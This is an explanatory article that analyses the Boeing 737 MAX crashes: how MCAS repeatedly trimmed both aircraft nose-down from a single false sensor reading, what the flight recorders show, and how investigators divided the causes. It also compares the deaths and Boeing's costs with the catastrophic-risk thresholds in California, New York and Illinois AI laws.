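# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes measured against the fifty-death and billion-dollar figures in AI law

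## The two crashes and the two legal figures

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, and all 346 people on board died. On both aircraft, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Regulators then grounded the type for twenty months in the United States and for longer in some other countries. Estimates usually put Boeing's costs at over twenty billion dollars.

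Those totals are much larger than the thresholds that three American state laws now use to define "catastrophic risk" from artificial intelligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois statute define it roughly as the danger that one of the largest general-purpose AI models will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property.

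An air disaster is a good case to compare with such figures because investigators know exactly how many people were on board and a listed manufacturer has to publish its losses.

### An old design with new engines

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, first certified in 1967, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an eighteen-month investigation. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017 as a changed version of an existing design, through an amended type certificate. The Malaysian airline Malindo Air flew the first paying passengers that May. Its Indonesian sister company, Lion Air, had ordered 201 MAXs in 2011, as part of what was then Boeing's largest single order.

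Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo and did so under heavy financial pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Both aircraft appealed to buyers mainly for their fuel economy, which came largely from new engines. Wider engines burn less fuel for the same thrust, but the 737 sits low and has little room under the wing. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher than on the previous model, the 737 NG. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also noted this change in its summary of the committee's findings.

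In the new position, the engine housings produce some lift when the nose is high. Because they sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, that lift tips the nose up further. In some conditions, the MAX would therefore have behaved slightly differently from the aircraft it replaced. In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) traced the development of MCAS to this problem.

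Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX handle like the older 737 NG. If it did, NG pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, with no simulator sessions. The FAA calls this "Level B" training, and Boeing made it a design objective. Simulator sessions cost money and take crews off the schedule, so avoiding them was a considerable saving for an airline with hundreds of 737 pilots. Boeing therefore used software to make up the difference in handling, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

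### Angle of attack, stall, stabilizer and trim

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. This differs from the angle of the nose to the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking with its nose level has a large angle of attack, because the air is coming at it partly from below. A small vane on each side of the 737's nose lines up with the airflow, and the aircraft's computers get the angle from the vane's position.

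Lift grows with the angle of attack until the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, and then much of the lift disappears. This is called a stall, and it has nothing to do with the engines stopping. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. To warn them, airliners have a "stick shaker", a device that rattles the control column when the aircraft comes close to stalling. A vane that wrongly shows a very high angle will set off the shaker even when the aircraft is flying normally, and this happened on both accident flights within seconds of lift-off.

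The stabilizer is the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge, but the effect lasts only while they keep up the force. To hold the nose at a given angle without that effort, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer with an electric switch on the control wheel. A trimmed aircraft flies more or less hands-off, but controlling one that is badly out of trim can take more strength than a pilot has.

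The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the 737 MAX's stabilizer scale as 0 units (full nose-down) to 17 (full nose-up), with 4 as neutral. The Ethiopian aircraft took off with its stabilizer at 5.6 units. Less than two minutes later, the stabilizer was at 2.1, and the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force to keep the nose from dropping.

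### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta for the Indonesian city of Pangkal Pinang at about 06:20 local time on 29 October 2018. Flight recorder data in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, show that the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run, and that the captain's column started to shake as the nose wheel lifted. A little over a minute after take-off, the first officer told a controller that they had a flight control problem. For most of the flight the captain trimmed the nose up each time the software trimmed it down, which happened more than twenty times by the House Transportation Committee's count. About a minute before the crash he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were mostly shorter, the stabilizer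 moved down to 0.3 units, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea at about 06:32. The crash killed 189 people (181 passengers, two pilots and six flight attendants). The impact destroyed the aircraft, and KNKT recorded no other damage to property.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi at 05:38 UTC (08:38 local time) on 10 March 2019, with 149 passengers and eight crew. This time the sensors agreed during the take-off run. Seconds after lift-off the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees, an implausible value for an airliner in a normal climb, while the right one stayed near 15. The software issued four nose-down commands. The third had no effect because the crew had cut the electric power to the stabilizer. The captain asked to return to the airport. After the fourth command, at 05:43:21, both pilots together could not hold the nose up. About six minutes after take-off, the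 aircraft crashed in a farm field near the village of Ejere, 28 nautical miles from the airport, leaving a crater about ten metres deep. All 157 people on board died.

Published accounts of the first crash differ in small ways. Some American documents date it to 28 October, because it was still the evening of the 28th in universal time. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019), a notice from Australia's transport investigators, gives the flight's length as about 13 minutes, but the recorders show about 11. A more serious discrepancy is that the usual total of 346 deaths for the two crashes leaves out an Indonesian diver who died while searching for victims in the Java Sea.

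### Twenty months on the ground

The MAX kept flying after the first crash, and the second came 132 days later. The FAA issued an emergency order stopping flights on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. China, the European Union, Canada and others had already stopped them. Many people expected a simple software fix and a quick return to service.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows why it took longer. Reviews of the two accidents found seven safety issues, and Boeing changed the software to rely on both flight control computers at once. The FAA tested the new arrangement for failures from 2019 until August 2020 and audited how Boeing had developed the software. FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020. On 30 September the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft for two hours after taking the training the agency proposed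 to require.

Dickson signed the order that lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 616 days after it began. Shepardson and Johnson (2020), in *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*, called it the longest grounding in the history of commercial aviation. Before flying the MAX again, airlines had to modify each aircraft and train their pilots. The FAA kept for itself the job of inspecting and certifying each new aircraft Boeing had built during the grounding. Boeing (2020) noted that the decision covered the 737-8 and 737-9 and applied to airlines under the FAA's jurisdiction. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, several months later in some cases. Hoffman (2021), in *Aviation Watch*, reported that American Airlines was flying the MAX again by 19 January 2021.

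The longer the grounding lasted, the more it cost, because airlines earned nothing from aircraft that could not fly and Boeing could not collect most of the price of aircraft it could not deliver. Two months before the ban ended, Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, already wrote of losses in the billions for Boeing. The estimate of over twenty billion dollars includes much more than the loss of the two aircraft.

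### How many times over

Set against the two lines, the figures come out as follows.

| | Size | Legal figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | 189 deaths | 50 people | 3.78 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 157 deaths | 50 people | 3.14 |
| Both crashes | 346 deaths | 50 people | 6.92 |
| Boeing's costs | over $20 billion | $1 billion | over 20 |

The laws count serious injuries along with deaths, but everyone on both flights died, so the count for those on board includes only deaths. Each flight alone exceeds 50 deaths by more than 100. Adding the diver would bring the combined total to 6.94 times the 50-death figure. The financial cost can't be divided between the two flights because the grounding followed from both crashes.

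Relative to the two legal figures, the crashes were much larger in dollars than in deaths, with a dollar multiple nearly three times the combined death multiple. The estimate of Boeing's costs is rough, but it would have to be too high by a factor of almost three for the two multiples to be equal.

The multiples compare only size. Whether the crashes fit the wording of the three laws depends on what the statutes mean by "property" and by a single incident, and on what kind of software they cover.

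## How MCAS turned one false sensor reading into a dive

MCAS was a small program inside the 737 MAX's flight control computers. Boeing added it to the Speed Trim System, which already trimmed the stabilizer automatically while the pilots flew by hand, mostly during take-off and climb. The two trim wheels beside the pilots turn whenever the stabilizer moves, so a 737 pilot who saw them turning on their own just after take-off had no particular reason to worry.

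### The rule the software followed

KNKT describes how MCAS worked on the aircraft as Boeing first delivered it. Written out as a program, it looks roughly like this:

```
A = angle of attack, from the vane on the active computer's side

START:
  if airborne, autopilot off, flaps up, and A > threshold(Mach):
      move the stabilizer nose-down, about 0.25 degrees per second,
      for a distance that depends on A and Mach
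      (at most 2.5 degrees at low Mach, 0.65 at high Mach)

  if A falls below a reset threshold:
      move the stabilizer back to where it was, go to START

  if a pilot presses the electric trim switch (at any time):
      stop, wait 5 seconds after the pilot's input, go to START
```

Flaps are panels that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed, and pilots retract them soon after take-off. The Mach number is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The computers also used pitch rate and true airspeed in the calculation. One degree of stabilizer movement equals one unit on the cockpit's trim scale.

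The version of MCAS that Boeing assessed in 2012 could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing made a late change in March 2016, extending MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed and raising the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer can move only about four degrees from neutral to the nose-down stop, so one full activation could use up more than half of that distance.

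In the Lion Air recorder data, MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the captain's trim switch did. During one six-second activation the stabilizer went from 6.19 to 4.67 units, or about 0.25 degrees per second. (Boeing's own description of MCAS gave 0.27.) The captain then held his trim switch for a total of eight seconds and brought it back to 6.27, which is 0.20 degrees per second. The rates differed because the 737's trim motor has a high rate for flight with the flaps out and a low rate for flight with the flaps in. MCAS used the high rate with the flaps in, while the pilots' switches used the low one. James Albright, a pilot who annotated KNKT's account in 2019, quotes a description of MCAS as giving "double-speed impulses", but in the recorded data it was only about a quarter faster than the pilots' switches.

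When the angle-of-attack vane works, MCAS lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, and the software moves the stabilizer back. A vane that reads 21 degrees too high keeps the reading above the threshold in most ordinary flight, so the software never moves the stabilizer back. The pilots have to do it with the trim switch, but pressing the switch also resets the software, which starts again five seconds later. According to KNKT, Boeing had assumed that a crew would use the switch to bring the aircraft all the way back to neutral trim.

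Pulling on the control column did not stop the movement either. On every 737, switches linked to the columns cut off the trim motor if a pilot moves the column against the direction of trim. But MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling up, since pulling up is how a pilot reaches a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore modified the switching on the first officer's side to ignore the pull while MCAS was active.

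Only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on a given flight, and each computer read only the vane on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated flight by flight. A faulty left vane could therefore disrupt the trim through MCAS only on flights when the left computer was running it. In December 2018, KNKT's investigators used Boeing's engineering simulator to test a faulty right vane with the left computer running MCAS. They got a stick shaker and warnings that the two sides disagreed, but they expected no false MCAS activations. Boeing had rated a false activation as a "major" hazard, a class that allowed MCAS to depend on a single vane.

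### Several activations in a row

If a MAX is flying slowly, with its flaps retracted and its stabilizer correctly trimmed at 6.0 units, and its active angle-of-attack vane reads far too high, MCAS moves the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees, to 3.5 units, in about 10 seconds. The pilots' trim is slower, so they must hold the switch for 12.5 seconds to reverse all of that movement. If they hold it for three seconds each time, they recover only 0.6 degrees each time.

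| Cycle | Stabilizer at start | After the activation | After 3 seconds of pilot trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 (nose-down stop) | |

Each complete cycle takes 18 seconds: 10 for the software, three for the pilots and five for the reset. The stabilizer hits the stop about 45 seconds after the first activation begins.

If MCAS trims the nose down for *m* seconds and the pilots trim it back up for *p* seconds, the stabilizer moves by 0.20*p* − 0.25*m* degrees over the cycle, with nose-up counted as positive. It ends where it started only if *p* is 1.25 times *m*. A pilot can keep *m* small by pressing the switch early, which interrupts MCAS, but each press starts the five-second countdown to MCAS's next activation.

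Under this rule, a crew that never touched the trim switch would get a single activation and be left at 3.5 units with a heavy column, while a crew that trimmed back a little each time would end up at zero. Pilots usually make small corrections and see what happens, which in this case would lead to the worst outcome.

In the simulator, participants had to pull the column back with significant force to hold the nose up after one MCAS activation. After two full activations with no trim back, one participant called the column "too heavy".

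### The flight that landed: 28 October 2018

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had flown with the same fault the evening before. Engineers at Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor that day because the captain's speed and altitude displays kept failing. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft then left for Jakarta as Lion Air flight 043 at about 14:20 UTC, with 182 passengers and another 737 MAX pilot in the spare cockpit seat.

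The captain's control column shook from liftoff for about 96 minutes. At about 400 feet he saw a message that the two airspeed readings disagreed. He handed control to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instrument, and found that his own was wrong. The crew retracted the flaps at about 1,700 feet and switched on the autopilot, which stayed on for about a minute. Once it was off, all the conditions for activating MCAS were met, and the system began trimming the nose down.

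The pilot in the spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to trim as he needed. A few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. After the third time, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain, who had never heard of MCAS, treated the problem as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency that pilots train for. He moved two switches beside the thrust levers to CUTOUT, which cuts electric power to the trim motor. The recorder shows that the trim movement stopped at 14:28:08.

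A few minutes later he switched the power back on. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. For the rest of the flight the crew turned the trim wheels by hand to move the stabilizer, and the aircraft landed in Jakarta at 15:56.

KNKT found the decision to continue to Jakarta highly unusual. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a stick shaker went off, and the crew continued to the destination on only five, including this one. None of the three checklists the captain used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and he took that as permission to continue.

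In his report after the flight, he listed the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a light for a pressure difference in the column's feel system. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, which the crew had put back to normal after landing. He also filed an electronic safety report saying the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

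### Lion Air 610, from the recorders

Flight 610 had the same aircraft and the same false reading as the previous flight, but the record its crew received left out how the previous crew had solved the problem. Times here are in universal time, seven hours behind Jakarta.

During the take-off run, nothing in the cockpit showed the crew that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. The MAX was supposed to display an AOA DISAGREE message when the vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but a software error made the message work only with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. The crew therefore saw the effects of the fault but no message identifying it. The captain's control column began to shake at 23:20:35. Over the next ten seconds or so, the crew also got a take-off configuration warning, an autobrake light and an airspeed disagreement alert, followed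 at 23:21:12 by an altitude disagreement alert. The first officer asked the captain whether he intended to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer.

MCAS could not act until the flaps were fully retracted, at 23:22:33. Over about the next ten seconds, the stabilizer moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet. At 23:22:41 the captain asked for the flaps to go out again, to the first setting. This was the right remedy, though he can't have known why. In its second-by-second narrative, KNKT describes the first stabilizer movement only as "automatic" trim, as Albright points out, but its analysis of the flight data attributes the movement to MCAS.

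Soon afterwards the left vane read 18 degrees nose-up and the right vane read −3. The wing was far from a stall, and the controller's radar showed a ground speed of 322 knots, but a recorded voice in the cockpit warned of low airspeed.

The flaps stayed out for more than two and a half minutes. The plane applied some automatic nose-down trim in that time, mostly in bursts of a second or two. This must have come from the ordinary speed trim function, because MCAS cannot run with the flaps extended. Then someone retracted the flaps again, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder. The flaps reached the up position at 23:25:27, and MCAS started in the same second.

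Over the next five minutes and 21 seconds, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain interrupted most activations within a few seconds and trimmed back. Adding up the durations in KNKT's log, the software trimmed nose-down for about 96 seconds and the captain trimmed nose-up for about 120. Given the two trim rates, that ratio of 1.25 is what he needed to offset the software. The stabilizer was above 5 units after most of these exchanges. The aircraft stayed in the air, with its altitude varying around 5,000 feet, so the captain was at least keeping up with the software.

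The captain asked for the first steps of the unreliable-airspeed procedure at 23:21:37, but the first officer had to look for the checklist and began reading it at 23:25:17. The procedure could not have helped much, because one step tells the crew to compare the airspeed indicators when the aircraft is "in trim and stabilized", and MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. Air traffic control also gave the flight eight heading changes after the crew reported a flight control problem.

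At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over "for a while". He did not mention the trimming, and KNKT could not determine why. At that point the stabilizer was close to its proper position. The table below shows what happened next.

| Time | Software trims nose-down for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Lowest stabilizer position | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
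| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ends | | | |

In these four complete exchanges, the software trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for 10. He trimmed for about 0.4 seconds per second of software trim, and he needed 1.25 to offset it. The sequence matches the worked example almost exactly and took about as long, with the stabilizer falling from 5.4 units to 0.3 in 47 seconds.

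The first officer was pulling hard the whole time, eventually with 103 pounds of force. Certification rules limit the force a pilot should need to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, and 10 pounds for a long time. At 23:31:33 he told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. By 23:31:46 his altimeter showed 3,600 feet and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The data recorder stopped eight seconds later. Over the whole flight it logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

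Nobody on flight 610 appears to have tried the cutout switches. Albright argues that the crew could have survived by using them, or by leaving the flaps out and returning to land. In simulator sessions, crews who kept the flaps at the take-off setting and returned to Jakarta had no significant difficulty, and crews who ran the runaway stabilizer checklist solved the problem. But the simulator crews knew what was coming, and the flight of 28 October had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch the aircraft while the other two dealt with the warnings.

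### Ethiopian 302: the switches cut off, then restored

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that pilots should use the cutout switches if they encountered runaway nose-down trim. The crew of the Ethiopian flight did so, which makes it harder to blame the second accident on a missed step.

The fault was different on the Ethiopian flight, where the left vane failed only after lift-off. The House Transportation Committee describes a crystal-clear day, so the weather could not have confused the crew. The crew managed to engage the autopilot briefly, which kept MCAS from activating even as the flaps retracted. When the autopilot disconnected, all the conditions for MCAS were met, and its first command came within seconds. This sequence comes from the Ethiopian investigators' recorder data.

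| Universal time | Event | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First command, about 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots trim nose-up briefly | 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second command | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim nose-up for longer | 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third command, with the power off | No movement |
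| 05:43:11 | Two short nose-up inputs, with the power on again | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth command, about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |

Cutting the power stopped the trim but left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, more than two degrees lower than before the first command. The pilots had to hold the nose up by force, and they could relieve that force only by turning the trim wheels by hand, as the Lion Air crew had done for more than an hour on 28 October.

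The pilots could not turn the trim wheels. The wheels move the stabilizer through cables and a long screw, so whoever turns them works directly against the air pressing on the tail. Pulling back on the column adds to the resistance, because it raises the panels on the stabilizer's rear edge, and the air pushing on them opposes the correction. The load also grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so it is about 85 per cent greater at 340 knots than at 250. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of about 340 knots. The first officer tried the wheel for a few seconds at the captain's request and reported that it was not working.

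The crew flew like this for about two and a half minutes, with the captain asking his colleague to pull with him. Then the electric trim came back. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs moving the stabilizer at 05:43:11, which could only happen with the power restored. It cannot show what the pilots were thinking, but they seem to have restored the power because only the motor could still move the stabilizer.

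Using the electric trim was a reasonable idea, but the crew needed to hold the switch longer. Returning from 2.1 units to the original 4.6 would have taken about 12 seconds of continuous trimming. Their two taps recovered 0.2 degrees and reset MCAS, which issued its fourth command on schedule and applied 1.3 degrees of nose-down trim in five seconds. The aircraft was already so fast that this put it into a dive neither pilot could stop. The recording ended less than half a minute later.

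### The version cleared in November 2020

Boeing kept MCAS because the MAX still needed it to handle like the older 737, but rewrote its software. The FAA's November 2020 directive made the new software compulsory. Each of the main changes interrupts the loop at a different point.

| Change | What it blocks | What it would have meant on the two flights |
|---|---|---|
| The computers compare both vanes. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. | A single false reading starting the trim | No activations: the vanes differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and about 59 on Ethiopian 302 |
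| MCAS can act once for each high angle of attack, and not again until the angle has come back down. | The restart five seconds after a pilot trims | One activation for as long as the false reading stayed high, against 26 and four |
| MCAS can never move the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't control the nose with the column alone. | The build-up of trim beyond the pilots' strength | A heavy column, but one the crew could hold |
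| The two computers check each other's trim commands and stop a faulty one. | A fault inside one computer | Nothing, since the computers did what Boeing had programmed them to do |

Comparing the two vanes' readings would have been enough to prevent both crashes. The other limits cover rarer cases, such as both vanes failing in the same way and so agreeing with each other. The Ethiopian flight also shows why limiting MCAS to one activation per event would give little protection without a limit on the size of that activation. The first command alone moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in the nose-down direction and left the captain pulling with about 90 pounds of force, more than the two-handed limit in the certification rules.

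Even with the new software, a bad angle-of-attack vane can still shake one pilot's control column and corrupt the airspeed and altitude readings on that side, so a crew today could face much the same first two minutes as the crew of Lion Air 610. To address this, the FAA required a working AOA DISAGREE message on every MAX, rewrote the emergency checklists and made pilots practise the failure in a simulator before flying the type. Boeing had designed MCAS to spare airlines the expense of that simulator training.

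## How investigators divided the causes

None of the official investigators disputes that MCAS pushed both aircraft down because of a false reading. They disagree about the role of other people who could have prevented the deaths, such as the mechanics who fitted the Lion Air sensor, the two crews and the airlines that trained them. How far the crashes count as an automation failure depends on how much those people contributed.

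Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation, so investigators do not settle causes the way a court would. Both Indonesia's KNKT and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau say they do not intend to assign blame.

### Indonesia's nine factors

KNKT counted as a contributing factor anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. It found nine and listed them in order of time, adding that the order did not show how much each one mattered. Sorted by area, they look like this:

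| Area | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Design | MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. |
| | The AOA DISAGREE message did not work on this aircraft. |
| Certification | Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. |
| | Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, the single sensor passed as acceptable. |
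| | Manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS. |
| Sensor repair | A repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor and did not notice. |
| Airline maintenance | KNKT could not establish that the engineer tested the sensor properly after fitting it. |
| | The log of the previous flight left out the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer checklist. |
| Crew | The pilots could not manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls together, partly because of weaknesses their trainers had already noted. |

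Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, overhauled the sensor in November 2017. It calibrated the sensor with a different instrument from the one in the maintenance manual. This instrument has a switch for absolute or relative readings, and on the relative setting it can introduce the same error into both of the sensor's resolvers, the parts that turn the vane's angle into an electrical signal. A final test on the same setting would not detect the error. Xtra had no written instruction for the switch, and the local FAA office had accepted the equipment without one. Tests in 2019 supported the relative setting as the source of the error, but KNKT could conclude only that this was the most likely explanation.

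On the day KNKT published its report, the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate. Xtra said the revocation did not mean it was responsible for the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The engineer in Denpasar should have caught the error. The recommended test fixture wasn't available there, so the engineer used an approved alternative, moving the vane by hand to three positions and reading the angles off a computer. Company procedure required a written record of the readings, but the engineer made none. The photographs the engineer later gave investigators as proof showed equipment from another aircraft. When Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) repeated the test with a sensor set 33 degrees off, the sensor failed. KNKT concluded that the method could also have detected an error of about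 21 degrees.

The airline's fault tracking was also weak. Lion Air treated a fault as repetitive after two occurrences in 30 days, while its maintenance contractor required three. In the days before the crash, the flight recorder showed three occurrences of speed and altitude warnings, but pilots logged only two. The flight of 28 October also met the definition of a serious incident, which Indonesian law required KNKT to investigate. The duty manager, relying on the captain's incomplete account, took it for an everyday fault.

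Instructors had noted the first officer's difficulties with aircraft handling and with finding the right checklist. Lion Air responded with extra briefings or rehearsals, which KNKT judged ineffective because the same problems recurred on the accident flight. But KNKT linked the crew's performance to the aircraft's design. The previous crew, which survived, took three minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to reach the cutout switches. A false activation did not look like the runaway stabilizer that pilots train for, because the stabilizer moved intermittently and pilots could reverse it with the trim switch. KNKT wrote that the design should not have allowed the situation to arise.

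KNKT investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said at a news conference in Jakarta that the nine factors "have to happen together", and that there would have been no crash if any one of them had been missing (New York Times, quoted in Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). His claim is stronger than KNKT's written definition, which requires only that a factor made the accident more likely. A factor can do that without being necessary for the crash, as some of the nine seem to have done.

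Before the report came out, Lion Air and Indonesian regulators complained that it blamed them too much, according to people the Los Angeles Times described as familiar with the matter. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, saw the report mainly as confirmation that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to notice.

### Ethiopia's report and the dissent

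The Ethiopian bureau published its final report on 23 December 2022, nearly four years after the crash. It gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, according to *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023). The recorder data support this within their limits, since the last MCAS command began the final dive.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the investigation alongside the NTSB. It objected that the Ethiopian report's contributing factors also all concerned MCAS, and that the report left out the crew's part in the accident.

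Under Annex 13, the country leading an investigation must send its draft report to the other states involved, then either incorporate their comments or, if those states wish, append them. The BEA (2023) said that it and the NTSB had asked from January 2021 for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance but had not received satisfactory changes. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 reported that the Ethiopian bureau neither incorporated the comments nor appended them in full, and that the electronic report only linked to an outdated version of them.

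#### The broken vane

The Ethiopian investigators thought the left sensor had probably failed because of "production quality defects", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The American and French agencies concluded that a bird had hit it. The French agency, the BEA, cites the sensor manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests, modelling and study of how the vane could break, which it says ruled out everything except an impact by a foreign object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian bureau had these results from September 2019 on.

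Although a manufacturer has an interest in clearing its own product, the recorder data fit an impact. The left angle-of-attack reading was normal until it jumped just after lift-off. An electrical fault could perhaps cause a similar jump, but a bird strike is the better-supported explanation because physical tests support it.

What broke the angle-of-attack vane matters for the manufacturer's reputation but much less for assessing MCAS, because birds do hit aircraft and an airliner has to survive the loss of one vane whatever the cause. Boeing's records showed 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or shortly after take-off over 17 years, mostly from angle-of-attack failures. KNKT considered these a reason Boeing should have foreseen such a failure.

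#### What the crew did before MCAS acted

Most of the French criticism concerns the first part of the flight. When the stick shaker goes off, 737 pilots should hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine power automatically), and lower the nose. The Ethiopian crew only lowered the nose. When a message then warned that the airspeed readings disagreed, they should have turned to another checklist, which also calls for the autothrottle to be off and gives a fixed nose angle and engine setting. The flight recorder did not store that message, but the BEA established from calculations and simulator work that it had appeared. The BEA also noted that neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording.

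The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded at about 1,000 feet. The false reading had pushed the autopilot's minimum speed above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The aircraft descended at 1,400 feet per minute, and the stabilizer moved from 5.6 to 4.6 units. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds. The damaged vane also stopped the autothrottle from changing mode, which left the engines at take-off thrust. The pilots did not reduce it, even when the overspeed warning sounded.

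The BEA wanted the report to list five more contributing factors:

- the crew did not apply the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first acted
- the captain insisted on engaging the autopilot
- the crew used too little electric trim after the MCAS commands
- the captain did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive
- the airline sent out its MCAS instructions only through a software system called Logipad, so it could not tell whether pilots had read and understood them

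The BEA added that the first officer had 300 total flying hours and seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker began. It also said the Ethiopian bureau had cut the passages showing his difficulties from the published transcript.

The point about thrust is strong, because speed made the trim wheels too heavy to turn and the crew could have kept it down. But the same broken vane caused both the autopilot's descent and the autothrottle's failure to change mode, so some of what looks like poor flying began with automation other than MCAS.

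The point about trim is weaker. The BEA reports that crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. But KNKT found that neither Lion Air crew consistently trimmed out the forces from MCAS, and by the BEA's own account the Ethiopian crew did not either. Since all three crews known to have faced the fault fell short of the expected response, the expectation was probably wrong.

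Outside the agencies, Guzzetti, who had harshly criticized Boeing in 2019, again acknowledged its responsibility but called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed" for hiding failings by the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on the flight, was distressed by the accounts disputing the report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* went furthest, accepting that mistakes in design and certification "set the stage" but reporting that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role.

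### What a judge and Boeing have said

Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the FAA over what it had told the agency about the MAX. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, a lawyer for the victims' families writes that the families proved all 346 people on board were "crime victims" under a federal statute, meaning that the offence had directly and proximately harmed them. The argument is that if Boeing had told the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. He also quotes Reed O'Connor, the Texas federal judge, as later calling the offence the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

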